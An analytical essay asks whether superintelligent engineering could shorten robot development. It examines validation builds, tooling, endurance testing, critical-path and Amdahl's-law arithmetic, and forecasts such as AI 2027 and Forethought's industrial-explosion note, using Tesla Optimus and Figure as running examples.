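# Can superintelligent engineering shorten the prototyping and testing of robots?

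## What lies between a robot design and a robot that works?

Robot development turns an idea for a machine into a product that a factory can make in large numbers and that keeps working in daily use. Engineers choose a layout, draw the parts, build a few copies and run them until something breaks. Then they change the design and build again, usually several times, while a factory prepares the moulds and machines for volume production.

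Some forecasts of advanced AI hold that superintelligence could shorten this whole process to months. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work, including engineering. Forecasters usually also assume it works much faster than humans and runs in many copies. Many engineers doubt the forecasts, saying that somebody still has to build the robot, run it, find out what fails and fix it, however good the designer is.

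Tesla is now trying to take Optimus, its humanoid (human-shaped) robot, through the whole sequence. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told investors on a call in October 2026 that most of a production line for a million robots a year was in place, but that reaching that rate would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A Tesla engineer on the same call said the hand and some custom gears were among the hardest areas. So a good part to follow through the stages is the actuator that moves a robot's finger, a motor with the gears, sensors and electronics that let it drive a joint.

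### From concept to ramp

A new robot goes through a concept stage, detailed design, first prototypes, three validation builds, field tests and a ramp-up to volume production. Tooling and qualification run alongside the later stages. Tooling means making the moulds, dies, fixtures and cutters for volume production. Qualification means testing to show that the design and its production process meet their stated requirements, including safety and working life.

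In the concept stage the team settles what the robot has to do and chooses its general layout. For a finger the big decision is where to put the motors, since a palm has little room for them. *Motor Unit*, part of the documentation for the Shadow Hand, a robot hand common in research laboratories, describes one answer. Twenty motors sit on the forearm, and each pulls on a joint through two cables (tendons), one for each direction. The small motors that drive the fingers have a power of only 3 watts and gears with a ratio of 131 to 1. Their tendons can safely carry 65 newtons continuously, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram load, though the motor at full power can pull with 110. Tesla also moved the finger actuators into the forearm in its latest hand, according to Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*

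Reversing a choice like this later is expensive. Smith-Eppsteiner and Braun, writing for the venture firm Innovation Endeavors, cite several studies that found at least 70% of a product's lifetime cost is fixed by the end of the concept stage.

Detailed design gives every part a shape, a material and a tolerance (how far its size can be off while it still fits). For the forearm, this means designing gear teeth, cable routes, circuit boards and a way for heat to escape. Firgelli's *Humanoid Robotics*, a guide from a company that sells actuators, advises designers to check the fingers' full range of movement in simulation before they machine the forearm shell.

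First prototypes then show whether the idea works. Teams build ten or fewer, often of only one subassembly, from printed or machined parts. Two parts may collide because nobody noticed the overlap in the computer model, a connector may have its pins in the wrong order, or the design may fail. Tendon problems appear later, because tendons stretch with use and the motor's position stops matching the finger's angle. Firgelli suggests planning for re-tensioning or measuring the finger angle directly. Measuring the angle may require a new sensor, which would send the forearm back to detailed design.

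The three builds that follow are the engineering, design and production validation tests (EVT, DVT and PVT), names taken from the electronics industry. Instrumental's *A guide to engineering builds* (2020) is a standard description. Two former Apple engineers founded Instrumental, which sells inspection software to electronics makers. Bolt, an investor in young hardware companies, describes the same builds with far fewer units in *The Illustrated Guide to Product Development*. The table gives Instrumental's unit count first, then Bolt's.

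| Build | What the team wants to know | Where parts come from | Units | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVT | Does one design meet every requirement for function, performance and reliability? | Production materials and processes, often with soft tools | 100–1,000; 20–50 | Up to about 40% of units fail; a revised part fails its reliability test |
| DVT | Does that design come off production tools with few enough rejects? | Hard tools | 300–2,000; 50–200 | Many units fail functional tests; a step such as gluing is still erratic |
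| PVT | Does the line keep its quality at full speed? | The finished production line | 1,000–20,000; 500 or more | A supplier falls behind; an old fault is still open |

Soft tools are moulds and dies made of a metal that can be cut quickly but wears out quickly. Hard tools, usually made of hardened steel, last long enough for volume production.

The forearm that enters EVT can differ a good deal from the one that worked on the bench. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, machined most of the parts of its second model, Figure 02, from solid metal. For the next model it turned to casting, moulding and stamping. According to Figure's *BotQ*, parts that used to spend over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now take under 20 seconds in a steel mould. When Figure introduced the new robot, it said the change had required redesigning nearly every component. A cast gear housing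 is a new part, so it needs its own testing even if the machined version worked.

Serious qualification testing starts at the engineering validation test (EVT). Fictiv, a manufacturing-services company, places life tests of buttons and connectors at this stage. For a robot forearm, the equivalent is running an actuator on a rig. Figure's reliability team uses ovens, dedicated actuator testers and tests that wear parts out faster than normal use. If a gear tooth cracks, the team changes the tooth design or the steel, then builds the whole batch again as a second EVT, because testing one repaired unit proves little.

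DVT usually takes place in the factory that will make the product, and government certification tests often use its units. Teams tend to declare this stage early. Instrumental considers a team that is still building side batches of 20 units with alternative parts to be doing a second EVT. Few robot makers own a suitable factory. ECNS's *Robotic sector shifts from prototypes to production* (2026) describes a shared pilot plant in Beijing that can build up to 5,000 humanoids a year. Its head, Liu Yizhang, says the industry's main bottlenecks are readiness for pilot manufacturing, standardised production and testing, and broken data trails between development and scale-up. Liu has an interest in emphasising these problems because he runs such a plant, but Tesla's troubles with its production line support his view.

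At PVT the design is supposed to stand still. The factory makes units for sale, and only a serious fault should reopen the drawings.

A field test puts the robot to work in the conditions it will be used in, and companies do not always leave it until last. Figure sent Figure 02, which it had designed as a prototype, to load sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, or about 25 weeks of ten-hour shifts, five days a week. The most common hardware failure was in the forearm, which had to fit three directions of movement, a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist motors, and moving cables into a tight space that was hard to cool. In Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.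 This is Figure's own account and it gives no failure counts, but the company has little reason to invent a fault in its own robot. The fix changed the layout of the wrist electronics, which is settled before the detailed drawings.

The ramp is the period when a factory increases production from its first units to its planned rate. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and a few hundred a week in August, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian summary of The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. The hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small components, workers still do much of the assembly by hand, and the automatic equipment does not always align the parts. Some touch sensors have also failed. Tesla plans to put the sensors in a replaceable glove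 in the next version of the robot, so a fault found during the ramp has led to a design change. These details come from unnamed sources, but they agree with what Tesla's own engineer said about the hand.

### Serial time and the critical path

Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must happen one after another. Adding workers or copies of an AI does not shorten it, though it can shorten parallel work, such as drawing the left and right halves of a gearbox cover.

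Planners work it out as follows. Let d(j) be the length of step j, and F(j) the earliest week in which it can finish. Then

F(j) = d(j) + the largest F(i) among the steps i that j has to wait for.

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets a project's end date, and shortening a step off that path doesn't make the project finish any sooner. The "largest" in the formula matters a great deal for robots because a build needs all its parts at once, so a finished motor has to wait if the gears are late. In an article on hardware schedules, Instrumental points out that one late part can delay the testing and redesign of every component.

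The chart below applies the formula to the builds. Most of the build lengths come from Instrumental and describe a typical consumer-electronics product. The DVT figure comes from *EVT vs. DVT vs. PVT*, a guide by the software vendor OpenBOM. The PVT figure includes only two weeks of assembly.

| Step | Waits for | Weeks | Earliest finish (week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Make soft tools | Released drawings | 6–12 | 6–12 |
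| B. EVT: build, test, revise | A | 6–9 | 12–21 |
| C. Make hard tools | B | 12 | 24–33 |
| D. Design assembly fixtures | B | A few | Before C |
| E. DVT | C and D | 6–8 | 30–41 |
| F. Revise hard tools | E | 2–4 | 32–45 |
| G. PVT | F | 2 or more | 34–47 |

The critical path is A, B, C, E, F, G. Fixture design (D) is not on it, because the hard tools take longer than the fixtures, so finishing the fixtures sooner would not bring DVT forward. The path takes roughly eight to eleven months from released drawings to the end of PVT, if there is no serious failure. Instrumental calls its schedule "optimistic", and a humanoid has far more moving parts than a phone. The total also leaves out concept, detailed design, first prototypes, field tests and the ramp. With a one-year ramp, the shortest Musk expects for Optimus, even the eight-month schedule grows to more than a year and a half.

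Some steps in this chart must happen in order, while others could overlap. B waits for A because nobody can test a moulded part before the mould exists. C waits for B only because the team does not yet know that the design is right; the toolmaker could start cutting steel on the first day. A team can overlap steps like B and C if it is willing to guess that the design is right. Many teams order hard tools at the end of EVT and run DVT on parts from revised soft tools while the toolmaker works, which takes E off the critical path and saves six to eight weeks on the figures above.

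Ordering hard tools before a design is proven can delay a project. Instrumental's *NPI* (the letters stand for new product introduction) compares two responses to a serious fault found in EVT reliability testing. A team that stops and builds a second EVT loses six to nine weeks. A team that continues and orders unproven hard tools loses eight to eleven, because it usually needs the extra build anyway and then has to rework the tools. Instrumental advises every team to expect at least one or two such faults. It sells software for finding faults early, so it has a reason to emphasize the delays from finding them late, but the comparison of weeks lost does not depend on that. Tesla seems to have taken the same risk on a much larger scale, with most of a production line installed while the design of its robot's hand is still changing.

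One way extra workers help is by preparing backup plans. In each build-test round, a hardware team designs, builds, tests and learns from a physical version of the product. It gets only a few rounds before the product ships, so it often prepares plans B, C and D together with plan A and tests them all in one round. This takes more parts and more design work, but may save a round.

### The question

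How much would a designer far better and faster than any human shorten the calendar time from an idea to a robot that works reliably when produced in volume?

Development starts when somebody decides to make a robot for some purpose. It ends when a factory produces the robot at its planned rate and the machines last as long in customers' hands as their specification requires. A prototype video or an installed production line is not enough. By this definition, Optimus is still in development. Musk named reliability as one of the things left to solve, including making sure that the robot does not wear out after a month of use.

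Such a designer could save time by shortening steps on the chart's critical path, by getting the design right in fewer rounds, or by guessing well enough to overlap steps that human teams have to take in order. People disagree about how much time each could save.

Whether AI can learn to control robots is a separate question from whether their hardware works. Musk lists the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as separate problems, and Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to train the AI. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by the founders of a robotics start-up, also treats hardware design and maintenance separately from data collection and model training. Hardware failures can slow the AI's training, since a robot with a broken wrist collects no data. But a robot whose forearm runs for years without a fault may still be unable to fold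 a shirt, and a better control program can't repair a cracked gear.

The supply of magnets, motors and batteries is also a separate question, though it partly overlaps with development. Figure, for example, spent about a year building a supply chain for parts that nobody was making in volume. Finding a gear maker and proving that its gears last counts as development, but producing enough magnets for ten million robots does not.

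## What do fast-takeoff scenarios assume about the speed of building robots?

Several forecasts assume a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months or a few years. They mostly estimate how quickly factories could then produce robots, and contain much less about how long it would take to develop a robot worth producing.

### A million robots a month

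*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these scenarios. It follows a fictional American AI company almost month by month, with its numbers justified in footnotes and appendices. The story splits into two endings, and in both, robots arrive in large numbers during 2028.

In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI that some of its own safety researchers distrust. By mid-2028, copies of that AI's successor think about 200 times as fast as a human, so each does about a century of thinking in half a year. The US and China create special economic zones where officials waive red tape and AI acts as central planner. The AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct human workers in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million new robots a month.

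In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer AI, and the robots come sooner. Design starts in February 2028, when the AI is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. American plants build about a million cars a month, so by the scenario's estimate, buying and converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. Output is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year, counting driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment along with humanoids. By May, the new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement.

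In AI 2027, the bottleneck is physical, and consists of buying and assembling equipment, then producing and transporting machines. The scenario covers testing in one footnote, where the AIs still need real-world experiments, but "substantially less" of them than human roboticists would. The footnote also attributes the speed to excellent simulations and good methods for transferring skills learned there to real machines. In addition, Tesla and other companies have already built large robot fleets and factories by 2027, which supply far more data than before.

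The footnote does not quantify "substantially less", but the story's dates require a big reduction. The start of February to the end of May is about 17 weeks, and on Instrumental's schedule, soft tools and the first validation build can take all of that time before anyone cuts a hard tool. The designers could avoid much of this by modifying robots that companies already make, which may be why the story mentions the fleets of 2027. But that part of the story is running late, since Tesla has delayed Optimus deliveries to late 2027.

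### Five times faster than wartime

*AI 2027* contains one explicit speed-up factor for industry, in an appendix on how fast a robot economy could double in size. In its scenario, industry converts about five times faster than American industry did in the Second World War. The appendix calls this reasonable if a million superintelligences run the conversion, but describes the estimate as "very uncertain".

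Kokotajlo explained the guess on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He started from what ordinary managers achieved in wartime, then looked at the spread in human ability. The best people at building up industry seem far better than the merely good ones, which suggests to him that nobody is close to a natural limit. He reasoned that if Elon Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as the other industrialists, and the team guessed about five.

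A wide spread among managers suggests that it is possible to do better than the best of them, but gives little indication of how much better. Musk is also an awkward example for robots. His Optimus line, planned for a twelfth of the story's rate, is held up because the robot's design is still changing.

That is a development problem, and the five-fold figure doesn't cover it. It describes how quickly a country can turn its plants over to a new product. Neither the appendix nor the interview gives a separate figure for prototyping or qualification. Suppose conversion would take C months without superintelligence and development D months, and that development has to come first. Speeding up conversion alone by five gives

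total time = D + C/5.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a value for C. It uses the example of Willow Run, the wartime plant where Ford reached a rate of one bomber an hour within three years of the government's request. If C is 36 months and D is eight months, the minimum for a consumer-electronics product, the total falls from 44 months to about 15. That is a threefold speed-up, and development takes more than half of the remaining time.

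Alexander describes the scenario as squeezing the three years into one. He says he is sceptical of this part, though he can object only from "vague heuristics" and thinks his colleagues have researched it well. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects regulation, lobbying and slow human adoption to delay the build-up "enormously", and that this is why it takes a whole year in the story. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, summarised this as a robot economy "in months".

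The team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo discussed on the same podcast in July 2026. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A is not a prediction, and much of the discussion was about how the US and China could agree to slow AI down. It therefore does not replace the robot dates in *AI 2027*.

### How fast robots could make more robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, instead considers how fast robots could multiply once they can build more of themselves. The group calls the paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

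The note describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from bringing average workers up to the level of the best, three from running firms as well as the top firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Some of that gain would presumably reach toolrooms and test laboratories, although Forethought doesn't apply it to them. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and factories run on their own. In the third, very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

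For the start of the second stage Forethought makes two estimates of the doubling time, T. Both divide the cost of some machines, K, by the value V that they produce in a year:

T = K / V.

(The note's summary table has the fractions upside down, but its worked figures follow this form.) One estimate uses all of American manufacturing, and the other uses a single humanoid robot.

| | Factories making factories | A humanoid paying for itself |
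|---|---|---|
| Cost, K | $5.40 of buildings and machines... | About $100,000 for a robot |
| Value a year, V | ...for every $2.60 of value added in 2022 | $240,000: a $40,000 wage, times 3 for working day and night, times 2 for matching the most productive workers |
| First result | About 2 years | 5 months |
| What lengthens it | Complex factories often take over a year to build; the sum leaves out human labour, roughly half of costs | New factories have to pay off within one doubling instead of over ten years, and rushed construction costs more; this brings it to 1–2 years |
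| What shortens it | Running day and night; AI management, by a factor of 2 to 4 | No human office work to pay for, by a factor of up to 2 |
| Final result | 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

Forethought puts more weight on the first column, but neither column includes development time. Both estimates assume today's physical technology, plus AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies. In the second, hypothetical robots "drop from the sky tomorrow", do every physical task as well as a human and cost what today's robots cost. The only long lead time in either estimate is the year or two it takes to build a factory. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought says it would take years to produce millions of humanoids once somebody has developed perfect ones, so that timeline also starts after development ends. Forethought models later improvements with experience curves,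 which tie falling costs to the number of units made, and makes no separate allowance for testing each new design.

For a large fleet the omission costs little. If development takes D years and the fleet then grows from N₀ robots to N with a constant doubling time, the whole process takes

t = D + T × log₂(N/N₀).

Forethought says that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots at the time of writing. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at one year each, and two years of development would extend that to twelve. Forethought expects later doublings to go faster, which would make those two years a larger share of the total. The time to build the first robot good enough to be worth copying is entirely development time. Development time also matters a great deal in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where everything from design to mass production has to fit into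 2028.

Forethought is also less certain about T than the table suggests. The main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The latest doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

### Is today's hardware good enough?

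A forecaster can leave out the time needed to develop new robot hardware if existing robot bodies only need better control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to this view in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He writes that he used to expect robotics to slow AI's effects but changed his mind, because robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved" and what remains is mainly a machine-learning problem. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but no similar store of robot movements exists. He expects automated researchers, perhaps 100 million working at 100 times human speed, to find training methods that get around this lack of data.

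He gives no figures for how strong the hardware is or how long it lasts, but he allows that robots might cause "a few years of delay", which is much slower than the pace in *AI 2027*. Two of his three reasons are physical. Tests on real machines are slower than simulated ones, and the first robots have to be made in factories that robots didn't build. He also expects a million times more research effort to make AI progress only about ten times faster, largely because experiments need computing power. Physical trials could hold robot research back at least as much.

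Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disputes the claim about hardware, arguing that current robots couldn't do everything people do even with ideal software. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand. The Shadow Hand, the research hand with its motors in the forearm, can lift 4, and NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can lift 9. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the essay cites have 17 and 94 sensors. The essay argues that closing this gap will take new kinds of hardware, and its examples come from a programme at ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. One project is a skin that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Another replaces a gearbox with an arrangement of magnets, and a third layers liquid droplets between electrodes so that the stack grips when current flows.

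The essay says AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts for all of these, but somebody would still have to make and test them. Simulation would only imperfectly predict how a material holds up to a month of hard use. The magazine concludes that very good AI would reduce the number of build-test rounds but not eliminate them, and that the time needed to make prototypes would then determine the speed of development.

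The figures for strength and touch do show a wide gap, but the inference that robots therefore need new hardware is weaker. An agency that wants big leaps will fund projects that promise them, so its list shows what would help a robot rather than what a robot must have. The essay says that today's hardware with better software could do some useful jobs, and argues against the claim that robots could soon do all of them. It also gives no estimate of how long the trials would take. If each round needed a month to make the parts and a month to wear them out, six rounds would fit into a year, so trials could limit the speed of development without adding many years.

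A reader commented beneath the essay that after an intelligence explosion the AI could steer the robots itself. The reader argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remotely controlled robot in hours, and that a superintelligent AI should do at least as well. The reader recalled a video, probably more than ten years old, of such a robot folding sheets and clearing a table, and had the impression that these machines are cheaper and easier to mass-produce than most people assume, but admitted to being no expert.

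The reply is right about control. If a person can fold a sheet by operating a robot's arms, the arms are capable enough and the robot lacks only the software to do it alone. Kokotajlo relies on the same idea in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he asks listeners to picture superintelligences steering Optimus's arms from a data centre. He expects the superintelligences to learn this very quickly and sees producing enough robots as more of a bottleneck.

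Neither the video nor the picture of Optimus shows how long the arms would last. Once worn-out robots leave a fleet as fast as new ones join it, the fleet stops growing at

fleet = robots made per month × working life in months.

If factories build a million robots a month and each lasts five years, the fleet grows to 60 million. If each robot wears out after a month, the outcome Musk wants to rule out for Optimus, the fleet never exceeds one million, however well the AI controls the robots.

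Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate much the same point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids are held back more by their AI than by their bodies. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, so better AI would have plenty of robots to control. Lee thinks the bodies also need work, especially their hands, battery life and ease of repair. He says a robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying. He expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with human abilities and 100 million or more cheap robots that are easy to repair.

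Lee's evidence is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. He once wrote that the robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't, though the company had grown a lot. He isn't sure exactly why, and suggests reliability, the labour of maintaining the robots and thin profits. A government racing to build robots could ignore thin profits, but its robots would still break down. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is also based on human companies, so it is weak evidence of what superintelligent engineers could do.

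Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. He adds that if an AI needed only about a thousand bodies, it could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing them. The teleoperation reply works best in this case, with a small first fleet doing a limited set of jobs. A few thousand clumsy robots could help build the next model, but making a million a month would require a more durable body.

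### The estimate nobody has made

Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, find the same gap in forecasts about advanced AI generally. The piece gives their own informal view and appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They say the usual argument is that AI improves very fast once it automates AI research, and that enough very capable AIs can then invent almost anything within a year or two. They find the first claim quite plausible. The second depends on how hard each invention is, and they say almost nobody is working that out.

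Denain and Ho also accept that living things prove that physical things can double quickly, but doubt that such comparisons tell us much about AI. Forethought uses fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks, to guess how fast robots might eventually multiply. *AI 2027* uses insects and algae.

One proposal is to work out detailed engineering routes to particular technologies, stating the AI's abilities explicitly. Since nobody knows what a superintelligence would think of, the proposal suggests starting with something easier to picture, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts at nearly all mental work. If those could develop the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the exercise would at least show which step held them up. For a robot forearm, this would mean estimating the shortest possible time for each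 tooling step, build and life test.

Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of such work, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that could double in size within weeks. Binder assumes an economy with abundant robot labour, so his calculation leaves out the time needed to develop the robots.

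## How much time does faster thinking save by itself?

A simple formula adds up the weeks that a robot project takes:

project time = rounds × (design + build + test) + final tooling + endurance testing.

The rounds are build-test rounds, final tooling means making the hard tools, and endurance testing means running finished machines long enough to find out whether they last. The formula leaves out the concept stage, field tests and the ramp. It also assumes that every round takes the same time and that no steps overlap. Real projects rarely meet these assumptions, but the formula is good enough to show which steps take the most time.

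### An invented project of 120 weeks

The project in this example is invented, with plausible round numbers. The 12 weeks for tooling match what Instrumental allows for hard tools in consumer electronics, and the other numbers are guesses.

Suppose a team needs five rounds, each with 8 weeks of design, 6 of building and 4 of testing. It then spends 12 weeks on final tooling and 18 on endurance testing. The rounds take 90 weeks and the final stages 30, for a total of 120 weeks, or a bit over two years. The table starts from this schedule and speeds up one thing at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

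| Change | Calculation | Weeks | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × (8 + 6 + 4) + 12 + 18 | 120 | 1 |
| Design takes no time | 5 × (6 + 4) + 12 + 18 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Two rounds are enough | 2 × (6 + 4) + 12 + 18 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Building and testing take half as long | 2 × (3 + 2) + 12 + 18 | 40 | 3 |
| Tooling and endurance testing take half as long | 2 × (3 + 2) + 6 + 9 | 25 | 4.8 |

Instant design saves a third of the time. Any further savings must come from doing fewer rounds of prototyping and testing, which assumes that good reasoning can replace some experiments, or from speeding up the physical work.

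The order of the rows affects how much time each change appears to save. If each change is made alone to the original project, going from five rounds to two saves 54 weeks, more than the 40 saved by instant design, because skipping a round also skips its design work. Halving the building and testing time saves 25 weeks, and halving the final stages saves 15.

The last steps matter more as the other work gets faster. Once design is instant, two rounds are enough, and building and testing take half as long, the final stages make up 30 of the remaining 40 weeks. A designer who got everything right without building a prototype would still wait 30 weeks for the tools and the endurance test.

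### Amdahl's law

The limit on what instant design can save is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Let s be the share of the project's time that goes into thinking, and suppose that thinking becomes k times faster. Everything else still takes 1 − s of the original time and the thinking now takes s/k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

As k grows, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s). In the invented project, s is 40/120, or one third, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.5. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Making that function infinitely fast would make the whole program at most four times faster.

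Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument in 1967, when some engineers thought that computers could only get much faster by linking many processors together. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he estimated that about 40% of the instructions a computer ran were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to between five and seven times.

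Raising k soon makes little difference to the length of the robot project. A designer who thinks 10 times faster than a human team finishes in 84 weeks. At 200 times, the speed *AI 2027* gives its AI in mid-2028, the project takes 80 weeks and about a day and a half. Forecasters who disagree about whether superintelligence will think 10 or 1,000 times faster than people would therefore differ by less than four weeks on how long this project takes.

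The value of s matters more, and it is easy to underestimate because the other stages also involve thinking. Somebody has to choose a supplier, answer a machinist's question about a drawing and work out what is causing a strange noise on the test rig. If a quarter of the 80 weeks outside design were thinking, the total would be 60 weeks, half the project, and the maximum speed-up would rise to two. To make the whole project ten times faster, thinking would have to fill at least 90% of the calendar.

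### What parallel copies add

Superintelligence would also run in many copies, and Amdahl's law can understate the gain from working in parallel. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported that three programs at Sandia National Laboratories, including one that calculated the stresses in a beam, ran more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors. The serial part was 0.4 to 0.8% of the work, so Amdahl's formula allows a gain of only about 110 to 200 times for a problem of fixed size. Gustafson got more because he let the problem grow with the machine. He argued that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger and finer calculation in the same time.

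Robot designers could use extra copies in the same way. Ten weeks of building and testing would still take ten weeks with a million copies, but the team could get more done in that time. At 200 times human speed, a single copy could do 38 years of thinking while it waited for parts and test results. The team could also build several designs at once.

Suppose each version of a gear has a 30% chance of passing its test, and that different versions fail for unrelated reasons. A team that tries one version per round needs 3.3 rounds on average. If it tries five at once, the chance that at least one passes is

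1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%,

and the average drops to 1.2 rounds. No round is any shorter, but the team needs about two fewer of them.

But this works only if the versions fail for unrelated reasons. If all the copies underestimate how hot the forearm gets, all five gears may fail, and copies of one AI seem more likely than five human teams to share a mistake like that. Five versions also need five sets of parts and room on the test rigs, which more copies of the AI don't supply.

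Copies help least when each round depends on the previous round's result. If the gears crack after a week, the team won't learn that a tendon frays in the third month until it has fixed the gears and run another build. A project with three faults, each hiding the next, needs at least four builds, three that fail and one that passes, unless a build happens to avoid a fault that nobody has seen yet.

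A team can break some of these chains by testing a tendon alone on a rig, with a motor strong enough not to fail first. This misses faults caused by parts affecting each other. The wrist fault that Figure found at BMW may have been one of these, since several parts shared a cramped space.

### Where optimists and sceptics disagree

Even if design takes no time, estimates of the invented project's length can differ by a factor of four, depending on the number of rounds and the speed of physical work they assume. The table gives the project's length in weeks with instant design for different values of both.

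| Rounds | Physical work as before | Building and testing halved | Final stages halved | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 55 | 65 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 20 |

A sceptic who thinks robots will always need about five rounds, and that physical work will stay slow, expects 80 weeks. An optimist who thinks one round is enough and all physical work can go twice as fast expects 20. Either change alone would cut the 80 weeks to 40. With only one round, halving the final stages saves 15 weeks and halving building and testing saves 5, so anyone who expects very few rounds should care most about tooling and endurance.

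The optimist's 20 weeks is only six times faster than the original project, and the dates in *AI 2027* leave its designers even less time, about 17 weeks. In the invented project, that would be enough for two four-week rounds plus nine weeks for tooling and endurance testing together, less than a third of the original 30. Anyone who finds those dates plausible therefore has to believe either that endurance testing can shrink a great deal, which is disputed, or that the first robots don't need to last. Lee's point that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns would support skipping much of the endurance testing, but only for a small fleet.

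Sceptics can also point out that the formula leaves out the ramp. If the ramp takes a year, the original project grows to 172 weeks and instant design makes it only 1.3 times faster. Even with every change in the first table, the project takes 77 weeks, two thirds of which is the ramp.

Overlapping steps strengthens the optimists' case. If endurance testing can run on machines made with soft tools while the toolmaker cuts the hard ones, the final stages take 18 weeks instead of 30. But parts from the hard tools may wear differently from the ones the team tested.

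### Weak links

Economists make the same argument about whole economies. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links." In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a large set of essential tasks.

The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, tasks are complements, like a robot's motors and gears, and extra motors are little use without more gears. In that case, even if machines could do unlimited amounts of every task but one, that last task would limit the output of the whole economy.

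Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula is Amdahl's limit, with costs in place of weeks. Jones and Tonetti apply it to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, and assume that this is a third of GDP. With σ at one half, infinitely good machines would multiply output by 1.5. Instant design gives the same factor in the invented project, because design's share is also a third. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which output would rise by only 18%.

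Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to research as well. He notes that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects growth to speed up a lot only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two groups disagree mostly because of how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. The timing of automation matters too. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of a talk by Jones sensible but expects economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

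The weak links in this debate are tasks that stay slow because people do them and people improve slowly, so the limit disappears once machines do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call the paper preliminary and describe its reliance on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines have taken over as "heroic".

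An 18-week endurance test is a different kind of weak link. Even if a robot loads the rig and an AI reads the sensors, the test still takes 18 weeks unless somebody finds a sound way to shorten it. Full automation, the economists' solution to weak links, therefore doesn't remove this bottleneck by itself.

### A measurement from software

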